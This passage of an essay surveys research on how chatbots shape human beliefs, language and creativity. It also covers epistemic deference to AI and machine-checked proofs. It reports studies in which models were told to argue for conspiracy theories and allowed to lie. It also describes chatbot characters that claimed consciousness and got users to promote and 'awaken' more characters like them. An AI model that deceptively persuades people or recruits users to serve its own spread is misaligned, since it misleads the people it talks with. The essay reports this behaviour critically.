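The political conversations lost more than half their effect in one month. The difference may be because people keep hearing arguments on both sides of a political issue, while someone who has heard a good answer to their main evidence for a conspiracy theory may need new evidence before they believe it again.

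Participants also became slightly less confident in conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed. Perhaps they had learned an idea about judging evidence and used it elsewhere. But they may just have become warier of anything that sounded like a conspiracy theory.

In June 2026 the journal Science issued an expression of concern about the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the published data. The main finding still looks sound. The corrected data, released in September as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, cover 2,044 believers and still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags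 paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

Similar conversations also weaken other false beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Conversations that addressed each person's own claims lowered their confidence in those claims more than simply stating that the claims were wrong. In *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, Uko (2026) reports that chatbots can also counter emerging conspiracy theories before people become attached to them.

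Chatbots can persuade people of both true and false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models talk to 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They told the models to argue either for or against it and allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the chatbots that promoted conspiracies as more informative.

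The truth did have some advantages. More people changed their minds by a large amount after conversations that argued against a theory than after conversations that argued for it. Later corrections could also undo the effect of arguing for a theory. Conversations against the theory had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while conversations in favour had little. People may therefore be less likely to spread a false conclusion they have accepted, although a mock post is only a rough guide to what someone would share.

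Developers can also limit how well models promote conspiracies. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused.

### Answers accepted without checking

If three printers take three minutes to print three posters, 50 printers also take three minutes to print 50 posters, because each printer prints one poster in three minutes and they all work at once. Many people first think the 50 printers would take 50 minutes.

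Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave puzzles of this kind to 1,372 people in three experiments. Many participants could ask a chatbot for help, but they didn't know that the researchers had set it up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed it about 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. Across all three experiments, they accepted about 73% of its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on their own intuition or deliberate thought.

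Some of these people would have got the puzzle wrong anyway, so those percentages overstate the chatbot's influence. Compared with people who worked alone, those with access to the chatbot were about 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access also made people more confident, even though Shaw and Nave had made many of the chatbot's answers wrong.

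People rejected a chatbot's wrong answers more often when they had an incentive to check them. According to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, small payments and immediate feedback raised the rate of overruling the chatbot by 19 percentage points, while time pressure lowered it by 12. So people accepted some of the wrong answers because they chose not to make the effort to check. That choice can be reasonable, because chatbots usually get easy puzzles right. But these answers took only about a minute to check, and people will presumably check even less when it takes an hour.

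Someone who accepts an AI's answer to a puzzle may still be unable to solve the next one. But people can sometimes learn a pattern from answers alone. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis task with help from an AI that made systematic errors. When they later did the task without help, they made the same errors, because they had learned a faulty rule that they could apply on their own.

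### Words that ChatGPT favours

People also pick up a chatbot's vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than people did, and the word soon became more common in scientific writing, though scientists may simply have been pasting in ChatGPT's text. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found words typical of language models in conference talks too, but speakers often prepare their talks in advance.

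Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted speech in podcasts for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, which they have since extended with data up to April 2026. They used software to pick out spontaneous conversation, partly from hesitations and repeated words, which left 824,634 episodes.

"Delve" might have become more popular even without ChatGPT, so the researchers needed to estimate how often people would have said it in that case. They took other words that ChatGPT neither favoured nor avoided, and weighted them so that their combined popularity closely followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then used this weighted mixture to predict how often people would have said "delve" after the release. If the prediction is 25 episodes out of 1,000 and the word appears in 36, its use is 44%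 above the prediction.

That was the size of the increase in science and technology podcasts between 13 and 18 months after the release. It was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the evidence for education was weaker. There was no increase in sports podcasts.

To see whether such a gap could arise by chance, the researchers made the same comparison for the words in the mixture, which ChatGPT should hardly have affected. A gap as unusual as the one for "delve" appeared about 1% of the time. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 were used more after the release and eight were used less.

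ChatGPT learned from people's writing, so it might have favoured words that were already becoming popular. To test this, Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis using each of 28 earlier months as a false release date. Use of the favoured words did not generally accelerate after those dates, but it did after ChatGPT's real release. This makes coincidence unlikely, though it can't show whether speakers got the words from chatbots, from articles written with chatbots or from each other.

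In an experiment on direct influence, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. The test came minutes after the game, so it can't show how long the habit lasts.

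The podcasts show that such changes can reverse. Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, and by early 2026 its use in science and technology podcasts was about 15% below the prediction. By then many people knew the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed more common than before.

A person who says "meticulous" instead of "careful" may not have changed any belief. Yakura and colleagues worry that more important associations or habits of thought could also spread unnoticed, but they measured only words.

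### Spirals

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025) describes something closer to the spread of a belief system. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Many belonged to people posting on behalf of chatbot characters that claimed to be conscious. The characters had similar interests, especially spirals and recursion, and encouraged their users to "awaken" more characters like them. CivAI's shorter version, *Parasitic AI*, calls the result a quasi-religious ideology.

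Lopez considers most of the cases parasitic because the characters get people to promote the characters' interests. But Lopez also says that psychosis is the exception and that many cases seem fairly harmless. One reader's reply to *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that the users may see themselves as helping vulnerable beings, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the experiments. Lopez searched for striking cases, so the collection can't show how common they are. There is also no comparison group to show what these people would have believed without chatbots. Some may already have been interested in mysticism and steered the conversation towards it, as Shanahan did when asking for the Xeno Sutra.

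The similarity between the characters also has several possible causes. The same model may drift towards the same themes with many users, in which case the themes do come from the machine. But users also read each other's posts and copy prompts that worked for others. To separate these causes, researchers would need to check whether spirals also turn up in the conversations of people who had never seen the posts.

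### Do labels and warnings help?

Telling people that they are talking to a machine doesn't prevent it from persuading them. Costello and colleagues told participants this in their 2024 experiments, and belief in conspiracy theories still fell. It fell more among people who trusted AI more, but it also fell among those who trusted AI very little.

Warnings about bias did no better in the follow-up on writing assistants, where telling participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. Science News reports that people remained susceptible despite a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. Readers can't learn from such a notice which sentences to doubt or which way the text might shift their views.

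People may prefer attractive AI text even when they know specifically how it distorts their opinions. Röttger and colleagues made writers aware of how AI had distorted their opinions. The writers objected to many of the distortions but still preferred the AI's version.

People benefit from a way to check what they read. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". A tool for checking its statements made them more sceptical. Such tools are probably most useful for factual claims, because an essay about the death penalty can be one-sided even if every sentence is accurate.

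The decline of "delve" suggests that people can resist an influence once they know exactly what to look for, although avoiding one word is easy. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies of biased writing assistants, now asks AI for help only after writing down some thoughts.

### Would unfamiliar ideas spread in the same way?

Nearly everything that passed from machines to people in these experiments was already familiar. People argued for and against the death penalty long before chatbots existed, and "delve" is an old English word. The studies show how machine text changes which existing words people use and which existing opinions they hold. Whether people influenced this way can still be thinking for themselves, and whether they become more alike, are separate questions.

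An unfamiliar word could probably spread much as a familiar one does. But people can use a word without having the concept behind it, as some of the packing-shed workers did with "beeper". If millions of people adopted a term coined by a model, that alone would be poor evidence that they had learned a new idea.

Conclusions may also spread without much understanding. People who accept a wrong answer to a puzzle because a chatbot gave it might also accept a right answer that nobody had thought of. Unfamiliar arguments could be more persuasive than familiar ones, because people have no replies ready. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire found that people were easily talked out of beliefs they had never heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing their teeth after every meal.

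On the other hand, the conversations about conspiracy theories worked by answering evidence that people had raised themselves, but people have no such evidence to offer about an idea that is entirely new to them. They may also forget the idea, or reject it because it seems wrong, as some participants in Brinkmann and colleagues' 2022 experiment did with the algorithm's early losses.

There is much less evidence about whether people acquire ideas they can use. Participants in the medical task applied what they had learned to images the AI hadn't labelled, and the people who doubted other conspiracy theories may have done something similar. The best evidence about unfamiliar ideas comes from games, where the grandmasters had to solve new chess puzzles.

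Most of the experiments on text didn't include such a test. If the gardener agrees that tomatoes need regular watering, we know only that the chatbot's conclusion was convincing. To find out whether the gardener understood the explanation, we would have to ask about the peppers.

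## Can people think for themselves while accepting what they cannot follow?

A gardener may make a good decision by watering tomatoes regularly on a chatbot's recommendation, even without understanding the explanation about calcium. People accept much of what they believe the same way from doctors, mechanics and encyclopedias. Whether they are still thinking for themselves depends on how we define the phrase.

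On one account, epistemic autonomy is self-reliance, which means believing only what you have worked out or checked for yourself. Kant made "think for oneself" a basic rule for avoiding error. A less demanding account requires only that you govern your own trust, which means that you have good reasons for relying on a particular source about a particular question and would stop if those reasons failed. A patient who asks how often a surgeon has done an operation, and then chooses a different surgeon, is governing her trust even though she couldn't do the operation herself.

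### Ninety-nine authors

The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that nobody can be self-reliant in everything they believe. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that a faulty carburettor kept stalling his car, but had no evidence of his own for either. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them. He had struggled with first-year calculus, and doubted that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity.

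Hardwig thinks these beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for them. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, such as evidence that the expert has studied the question properly and has no motive to lie. Someone who insisted on judging everything alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

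Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, about short-lived "charmed" particles. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group then spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. A single physicist would have needed about 160 years for this work alone, and one author expected the paper to lose its general interest within five years. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

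According to Hardwig, either people can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence or perhaps even fully understanding it, or only the team as a whole knows the result. Self-reliance would rule out this sort of team science, though it may still suit some people some of the time. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén defends self-reliance as an ideal for experts within their own fields. Ten geologists who each examine a rock give us better evidence than one who examines it and nine who take that person's word.

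Hardwig also says that a chain of people trusting each other has to end with someone who has the evidence, a condition that matters for machine-made results.

### Should an expert's view replace your own?

Even if you have good reason to trust an expert, you still have to decide how much your own opinion should count. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in a 2012 book that it often shouldn't count at all. Baril's review, which shares the book's title, *Epistemic Authority*, sets out the argument in four stages.

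The argument begins with self-trust. You can check a memory only by using other memories or your senses, so you have to trust your own faculties. *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski, 2017) extends this point to every conscious state. Other people have similar faculties, so consistency requires you to trust them to some extent too. On some subjects, you would get closer to the truth by believing what certain people believe than by working it out yourself. Zagzebski says that in those cases, the fact that they believe something should replace your own reasons rather than add to them. She also extends the argument to communities and to moral and religious authorities.

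You can replace your reasons and still remember them. A driver who stops at a red light still knows she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh that against the law.

Baril doubts that our reason for trusting ourselves extends to trusting others. Zagzebski says we should trust ourselves because otherwise our thoughts, feelings and actions would conflict. But if someone offered you a cupcake for trusting yourself, that would give you no reason to trust someone else, however similar their faculties were to yours. Avoiding inner conflict may likewise be a reason to trust only yourself.

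The legal philosopher Joseph Raz makes a separate argument based on track records. Suppose a specialist gets 90% of certain yes-or-no questions right and you get 70%, and your mistakes are independent of the specialist's. You will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the specialist will be right on 27 of those. If you always defer, you will be right 90% of the time. If you go with your own answer in half of the disagreements, with no insight into which half to choose, you will be right only 80% of the time.

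Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, accepts the arithmetic but points out that you do better by following the specialist except when you know the specialist is wrong. If you can reliably spot three of the ten mistakes, you will be right 93% of the time. To spot them, you have to keep considering your own reasons.

Zagzebski agrees that if your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the instruction seems outrageous only because of what else you know about pills, so you must have been weighing the doctor's word against that knowledge. This strong objection leaves Zagzebski with the claim that you should rarely overrule an expert, which Lackey could accept, since an expert's word can be very powerful evidence.

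Lackey also worries about people raised in cults, who may honestly judge that they do best by believing their leader. Jäger (2022) answers in *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, that such a leader isn't an authority if an authority must actually be better placed than their followers to know the truth. Jäger admits that this doesn't help anyone inside the cult find out that the leader isn't an authority.

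Experts may also be unaware of a layperson's good reasons. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to take another route at 5,500 feet, gave no explanation and took off. Bocheński followed. The instructor knew the route by heart and was probably right, but Bocheński couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his calculations, or learn what was wrong with them. Jäger thinks good teachers usually want pupils to see where their own reasoning fails, which pupils can't do if they set that reasoning aside.

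### Can a machine be an authority?

Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities. Other philosophers require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to give reasons. Rico Hauswald and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, think some AI systems can qualify if an authority only has to be in a better position to get the right answer. A system that reads scans more accurately than doctors would meet that standard.

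*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI can have genuine expertise. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) respond to a similar argument. They reply that AI could be a source of authority without being an expert, and that something might be both an instrument and an expert. A patient deciding whether to believe a scan result has little need to settle this, because the result is equally likely to be right either way.

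Accountability is a more serious problem. Koskinen (2023) observes in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that scientists who can't check each other's work are widely thought to need to trust one another, which is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. A physicist who fakes data can lose their career, but there is no comparable penalty for a model. Its developers can answer for it in some ways, though they may not know how it reached a particular result.

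People usually decide how far to trust an instrument from experience with it, as *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out, but they trust doctors for their training and knowledge. Neither approach works well for a chatbot. It can talk like a doctor without having a doctor's training. Unlike a thermometer, it also does thousands of different jobs, so its record on tax questions is weak evidence of how well it understands rashes.

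Lange argues that AI strengthens the objections to Zagzebski's view. Someone impressed by a system's record may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no other reasoning to replace it. Lange adds that AI systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt. Language models now often do, and they also explain their answers, but their explanations may not show how they reached them.

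Lange's alternative is to treat a reliable system's output as one reason among others. In practice, you defer unless one of four things is true:

- the question is outside the area in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- you have reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This is a workable way to decide how much to trust a system. You can use it without knowing how the system works, but you need to know where people have tested it, and users of a general chatbot seldom know this.

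### A proof that nobody has read

Knowing that a theorem is true is different from understanding why, and mathematicians argued about the difference long before language models existed. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, which a computer took more than 1,000 hours to check.

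In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this proof meant changing the idea of proof itself. Mathematicians could go through a traditional proof step by step, but here they had to rely on evidence that a machine had worked properly, as scientists rely on an experiment. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who trusted a genius called Simon so completely that they accepted "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Relying on a computer has the same form, though people have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon.

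Proof checkers such as Lean have made that evidence much stronger. But if nobody has read a proof, people still believe the theorem because of what they know about the programs that checked it.

In a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston argued that the dispute over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its correctness. He thought people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes another of his remarks: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Early in his career, Thurston had proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but published them in a style that few people could understand. Other mathematicians soon left the subject, although much remained to be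 done.

By Thurston's standard, a proof that machines have checked and nobody has read is missing something, even if it contains no errors. In *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025), an online exchange about AI-written proofs, Terence Tao suggests that it may lack what people learn while searching for a proof. They try different strategies, compare them with earlier work and learn from failures, and some of what they learn shows in how they present the result. A machine's proof can pass every test and contain none of this. Bessis, a former research mathematician, gives an example of what a theorem leaves out. Proving one of his best results took only a few pages of fairly ordinary mathematics. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book by other people.

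There is also a good case that accepting such a proof is ordinary deference. Timothy Chow says in the same exchange that if people have properly vetted an argument, its origin surely doesn't matter. Mathematicians regularly use theorems whose proofs they have never read. Even when they read a proof, they take some of it on trust, because published proofs leave out steps. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who has ever submitted an article that strictly follows the formal definition of a proof. A Lean proof comes much closer to that definition, so someone who relies on it may be taking less on trust than a journal reader.

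People might also be able to recover the insight Tao describes from a model's failed attempts. Eric Vergo points out that software can save every attempt, while people forget or erase theirs. Tao agrees, and says that when he used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for mathematical constructions, the intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than the final results.

Little has changed, then, for one person using the theorem, but Hardwig's chain of trust ends in a different place. For the 1983 physics paper, it ended with people who had made the measurements, while for a proof that nobody has read, it ends with people who have run the checkers and know they are reliable. These people have enough evidence to know the theorem is true, but neither they nor anyone they could ask can explain why it is true. This was the case for much of the Riemann proof in November 2026, when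 people began rewriting it in a form they could read.

### A theorem, a scan and a favour

Suppose a machine gives you a theorem with a Lean proof, a recommendation, based on your scan, that you have an operation, and a moral claim you have never heard before. The moral claim is that lending a friend money without interest is wrong, because the friend can repay the money but never the favour. You can't follow the proof or the analysis of the scan. The argument for accepting what you can't follow has four premises, which hold to different degrees in the three cases.

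| Premise | Theorem | Operation | Moral claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a way to identify right answers without relying on the source | Yes, proof checkers | Yes, how patients fared | None that people agree on |
| The source does well by that test | Yes, for this very proof | Yes, on average | Unknown |
| The test covers your question | If the formal statement means what you think | If the tested patients were like you | Unknown |
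| You have no relevant reasons that the source missed | Almost certainly | Perhaps not | You may well have some |

Deference is easiest to justify for the theorem. You don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, because the checkers have tested the proof itself. Most of the remaining risk is in the third premise.

Nobody can test your medical recommendation in this way before you act on it, so you need the system's record on other patients, and an average can mislead. Suppose a system gave the right advice to all 950 patients without metal implants in a trial, but to only 25 of the 50 who had them. It was right 97.5% of the time overall, but for patients with implants it was no better than tossing a coin. You may also know something that isn't in your file, such as a bad reaction to an anaesthetic years ago.

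A doctor who passes on the recommendation doesn't necessarily help. Lackey imagines an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She hasn't seen the test results and is relying only on a competent colleague's word. The diagnosis is true, and she may know that it is, but she can't answer the patient's questions about it. Lackey thinks an expert should be able to answer them, and the same applies to a doctor who repeats an AI system's verdict.

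The moral claim fails at the first premise. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who points out that we have no uncontroversial way to check who is getting moral questions right. Some moral deference is still reasonable. Someone who often misses sexist remarks can sensibly take the word of a colleague they know notices them. But that person has seen the colleague get cases right, and no one has a comparable record for a machine's new moral ideas.

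Zagzebski might instead judge the machine by whether the beliefs you take from it survive your own careful reflection. But as with the cult members, those beliefs may survive because their source has also influenced how you reflect.

You can follow the argument for the moral claim yourself, though. If lending money is wrong because a friend can never repay the favour, helping a friend move house should be wrong too. You will probably reject that conclusion, and then either reject the original claim or look for a difference between the cases. Baril suggests that reaching moral beliefs through one's own understanding is an important part of living well. Even someone who disagrees with Baril has little to gain by deferring here.

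### Influence that bypasses reasons

People who defer to a source with a good record are responding to reasons, although those reasons are about the source. Machines can also change people's beliefs without giving them any reasons. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, people's opinions shifted even if they had accepted none of the suggestions, and few noticed the bias.

Coeckelbergh's *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025) is about people's control over forming and revising their beliefs. His example is Claire, who grew up among white supremacists, has learned that there is no scientific evidence for their view, and wants to stop believing it. AI could make this harder. A propagandist could use it to target her, or software that recommends posts could leave her in an "epistemic bubble" where she rarely sees opposing views. AI could also show her a correlation between skin colour and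 success in her society without explaining the cause.

Claire remains free to change her mind, but keeping her old belief takes less effort. Coeckelbergh compares this to a nudge, such as putting certain products where shoppers will see them first. A bubble can have this effect even if nobody wants Claire to stay a racist.

Claire can reason about the correlation, for instance by asking whether discrimination explains it, whereas the bubble keeps arguments from reaching her, so she can't question them. But her family and neighbours gave her the belief without AI, so machines aren't the only source of influence that bypasses reasons.

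One way to tell the two kinds of influence apart is to ask whether bad reasons would have persuaded you just as well. If a chatbot answers your main argument and you check the answer, a bad answer will probably fail to persuade you. If it makes more factual claims than you can check, as the most persuasive chatbots did, false claims may persuade you as well as true ones, so what looks like an argument can partly bypass your judgement.

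### Checks that don't require understanding

People can use some checks to decide whether to trust a claim without following the whole argument. Jäger reports three from the philosopher Thomas Grundmann: whether other authorities disagree, whether the source contradicts itself, and whether the claim conflicts with what is known in other fields. People can also test a claim's consequences. For example, someone who can't calculate a comet's path can still look on a clear night to see whether the comet is where the astronomer said it would be.

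The most useful part of a theorem to read is its statement, including the definitions. People who can't read it can ask who has read it and which checkers accepted the proof. For a medical recommendation, they can ask how well the system has done for patients like them and tell it anything it may have missed. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) want developers to make such questions easier to answer by demonstrating their systems' competence, making the systems' claims open to refutation and recording where information came from.

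A second opinion helps only if it is reasonably independent of the first. The same model may repeat its mistake when asked again, and different models can share mistakes if they were trained on similar text. Hardwig would add that consulting another expert makes you dependent on that expert too. That is a problem for someone who wants to rely only on themselves, but someone who wants to govern whom they trust can accept it if the second source would probably have caught an error by the first.

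Lackey recommends judging experts partly by how clearly they explain things, how well they listen and how open-minded they are, since laypeople can often recognise these qualities even when they can't tell who is right. This test is less useful with chatbots, which can be clear, patient and responsive while giving a wrong answer. A clear explanation is still valuable if you use it to predict something and then check the prediction.

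## Does using AI make people think alike?

People can check every answer a chatbot gives them and still end up with the same ideas as everyone else who asked. Suppose fifty teachers each ask a chatbot for a good way to explain fractions, and each gets a sensible answer about slicing a pizza. Without the chatbot, some of them would have used music or measuring flour instead. To find out whether AI makes people more alike, we have to compare different people's work, and then ask whether their thinking has changed too.

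### Measuring variety

Most studies compare texts. An embedding model is a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Researchers treat each list as an arrow and use the cosine of the angle between two arrows as a similarity score. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and about 0 when the texts have little in common. A group of texts with a high average score has little variety.

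These scores can mislead, because two texts can score as similar without expressing the same idea. "Time is a river that carries us along" and "Time is a thief that robs us slowly" make different points, but both are short English sentences that compare time to something familiar. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort answers to the same prompt by core idea. Answers that expressed different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7, compared with 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. A score of 0.7 may therefore show only that two texts answer the same question.

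Another approach is to count the ideas themselves. If *pᵢ* is the share of people who propose idea *i*, the effective number of ideas is exp(−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*). Suppose twenty people each suggest a theme for a party. If four themes are suggested by five people each, the effective number is 4. If 17 people suggest pirates and the other three each suggest a different theme, there are still four themes, but the effective number is about 1.8. This measure ignores wording, but someone has to decide which suggestions count as the same idea. The Vendi score that Artiles and colleagues used also allows for ideas that partly overlap.

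All these measures describe what people write, which can be similar even when their views differ. For example, colleagues who fill in the same report template produce similar documents but may disagree about the content.

### Better stories that resemble each other

In the best-known experiment, from the early days of chatbots, Doshi and Hauser (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, 2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

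Stories by writers who could request five ideas from an AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by those who wrote alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how suitable and publishable the story was. Writers who had done badly on a short creativity test beforehand gained the most, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases were about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores for stories written without AI. The stories became more similar to the AI's suggestions too, which probably explains why they became more similar to each other.

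Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. Suppose ten writers share the income from an anthology. A writer who uses AI earns an extra £100 for a better story, but makes the book more repetitive, which costs each of the ten writers £20 in lost sales. Using AI therefore leaves that writer £80 better off, whatever the others do. But if all ten use it, each gains £100 and loses 10 × £20 = £200, leaving each writer £100 worse off than if nobody had used it.

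The experiment found that the stories were better and more similar, but it didn't measure lost sales. If readers don't notice the repetition or don't mind it, there is no dilemma. The pattern seems fairly general. It also appeared in later studies of caption contests and collaborative storytelling, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*.

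### Supplying ideas or polishing them

A more recent experiment shows that the effect depends on what people use AI for. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had native and non-native English speakers write metaphors and explain them. Some worked alone, some received metaphors suggested by AI, and others thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help with the explanation. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the others in its group.

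| Writers | No AI | AI suggested metaphors | AI helped explain writers' own metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when AI suggested them, but not detectably when people thought of their own. Non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers when working alone, but this advantage mostly disappeared when the ideas came from AI.

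Dong and Yakura then repeated the comparison with the explanations included. This time, the texts of people who had used AI only for the explanation were also more alike than those of people who had worked alone. AI had made their prose more uniform but left their ideas about as varied, a difference that comparing only the complete texts would not have shown.

The same thing may be happening more widely. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts that found language models made the writing more uniform and less complex but did not change its core content.

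People also undo some of the sameness themselves. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, let people use a chatbot however they liked while writing short stories or ads for a camera. The chatbot's complete drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". But people rarely submitted a draft unchanged. After their edits and further requests, the texts were much more varied, though still less varied on most measures than texts people wrote alone.

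### The Artificial Hivemind

If AI's suggestions make people's work more alike, the variety of those suggestions matters. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended prompts based on real users' requests. Each model answered each prompt 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models wrote the same one, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Those two came from the same developer, but models from competing companies also shared whole phrases. In the study's most famous example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and their answers seemed to form a large cluster about rivers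 and a smaller one about weavers.

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this evidence and found that it overstated the sameness in some ways. In the original researchers' data, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. But so did 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas, so high similarity alone doesn't show that two answers express the same idea. The second cluster was mostly an artifact of the two-dimensional plot. Rivers appeared in 90% of the metaphors for time, weaving in only about 3%, and many rarer images in the rest.

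I find the 90% more worrying than two clusters would have been. But nobody has checked it against what people would write, and people have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the ones they received.

Newer models seem to give more similar answers than older ones. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The researchers asked for unusual uses of everyday objects and measured how similar the answers from different companies' models were. Similarity rose from about 0.5 among the earliest models to more than 0.6 among the latest. Some of this increase could come from a shared style, since the researchers compared each model's whole list of uses as a single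 text. For the requests from the Hivemind study, similarity rose much less, from about 0.66 to just under 0.68.

### Do scientists who use AI study fewer topics?

Scientific papers offer a test outside the laboratory. The version of *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) accepted by Nature analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 across six natural sciences. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI in the research, and experts confirmed that it was usually right.

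In one study, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. To compare the range of topics, the researchers converted the papers to lists of numbers, took equal-sized samples of AI papers and other papers, and measured how widely each sample was spread. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many scientists were working on the same popular problems without building on one another's work.

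AI-based research seems to concentrate on fewer topics mainly because AI needs data. A biologist with a new machine-learning method will look for a question that already has thousands of measurements, and so will others with similar methods. A topic's popularity and funding had little to do with whether scientists used AI to study it. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) also found that AI-based papers from 2004 to 2024 concentrated on fewer topics than other papers did.

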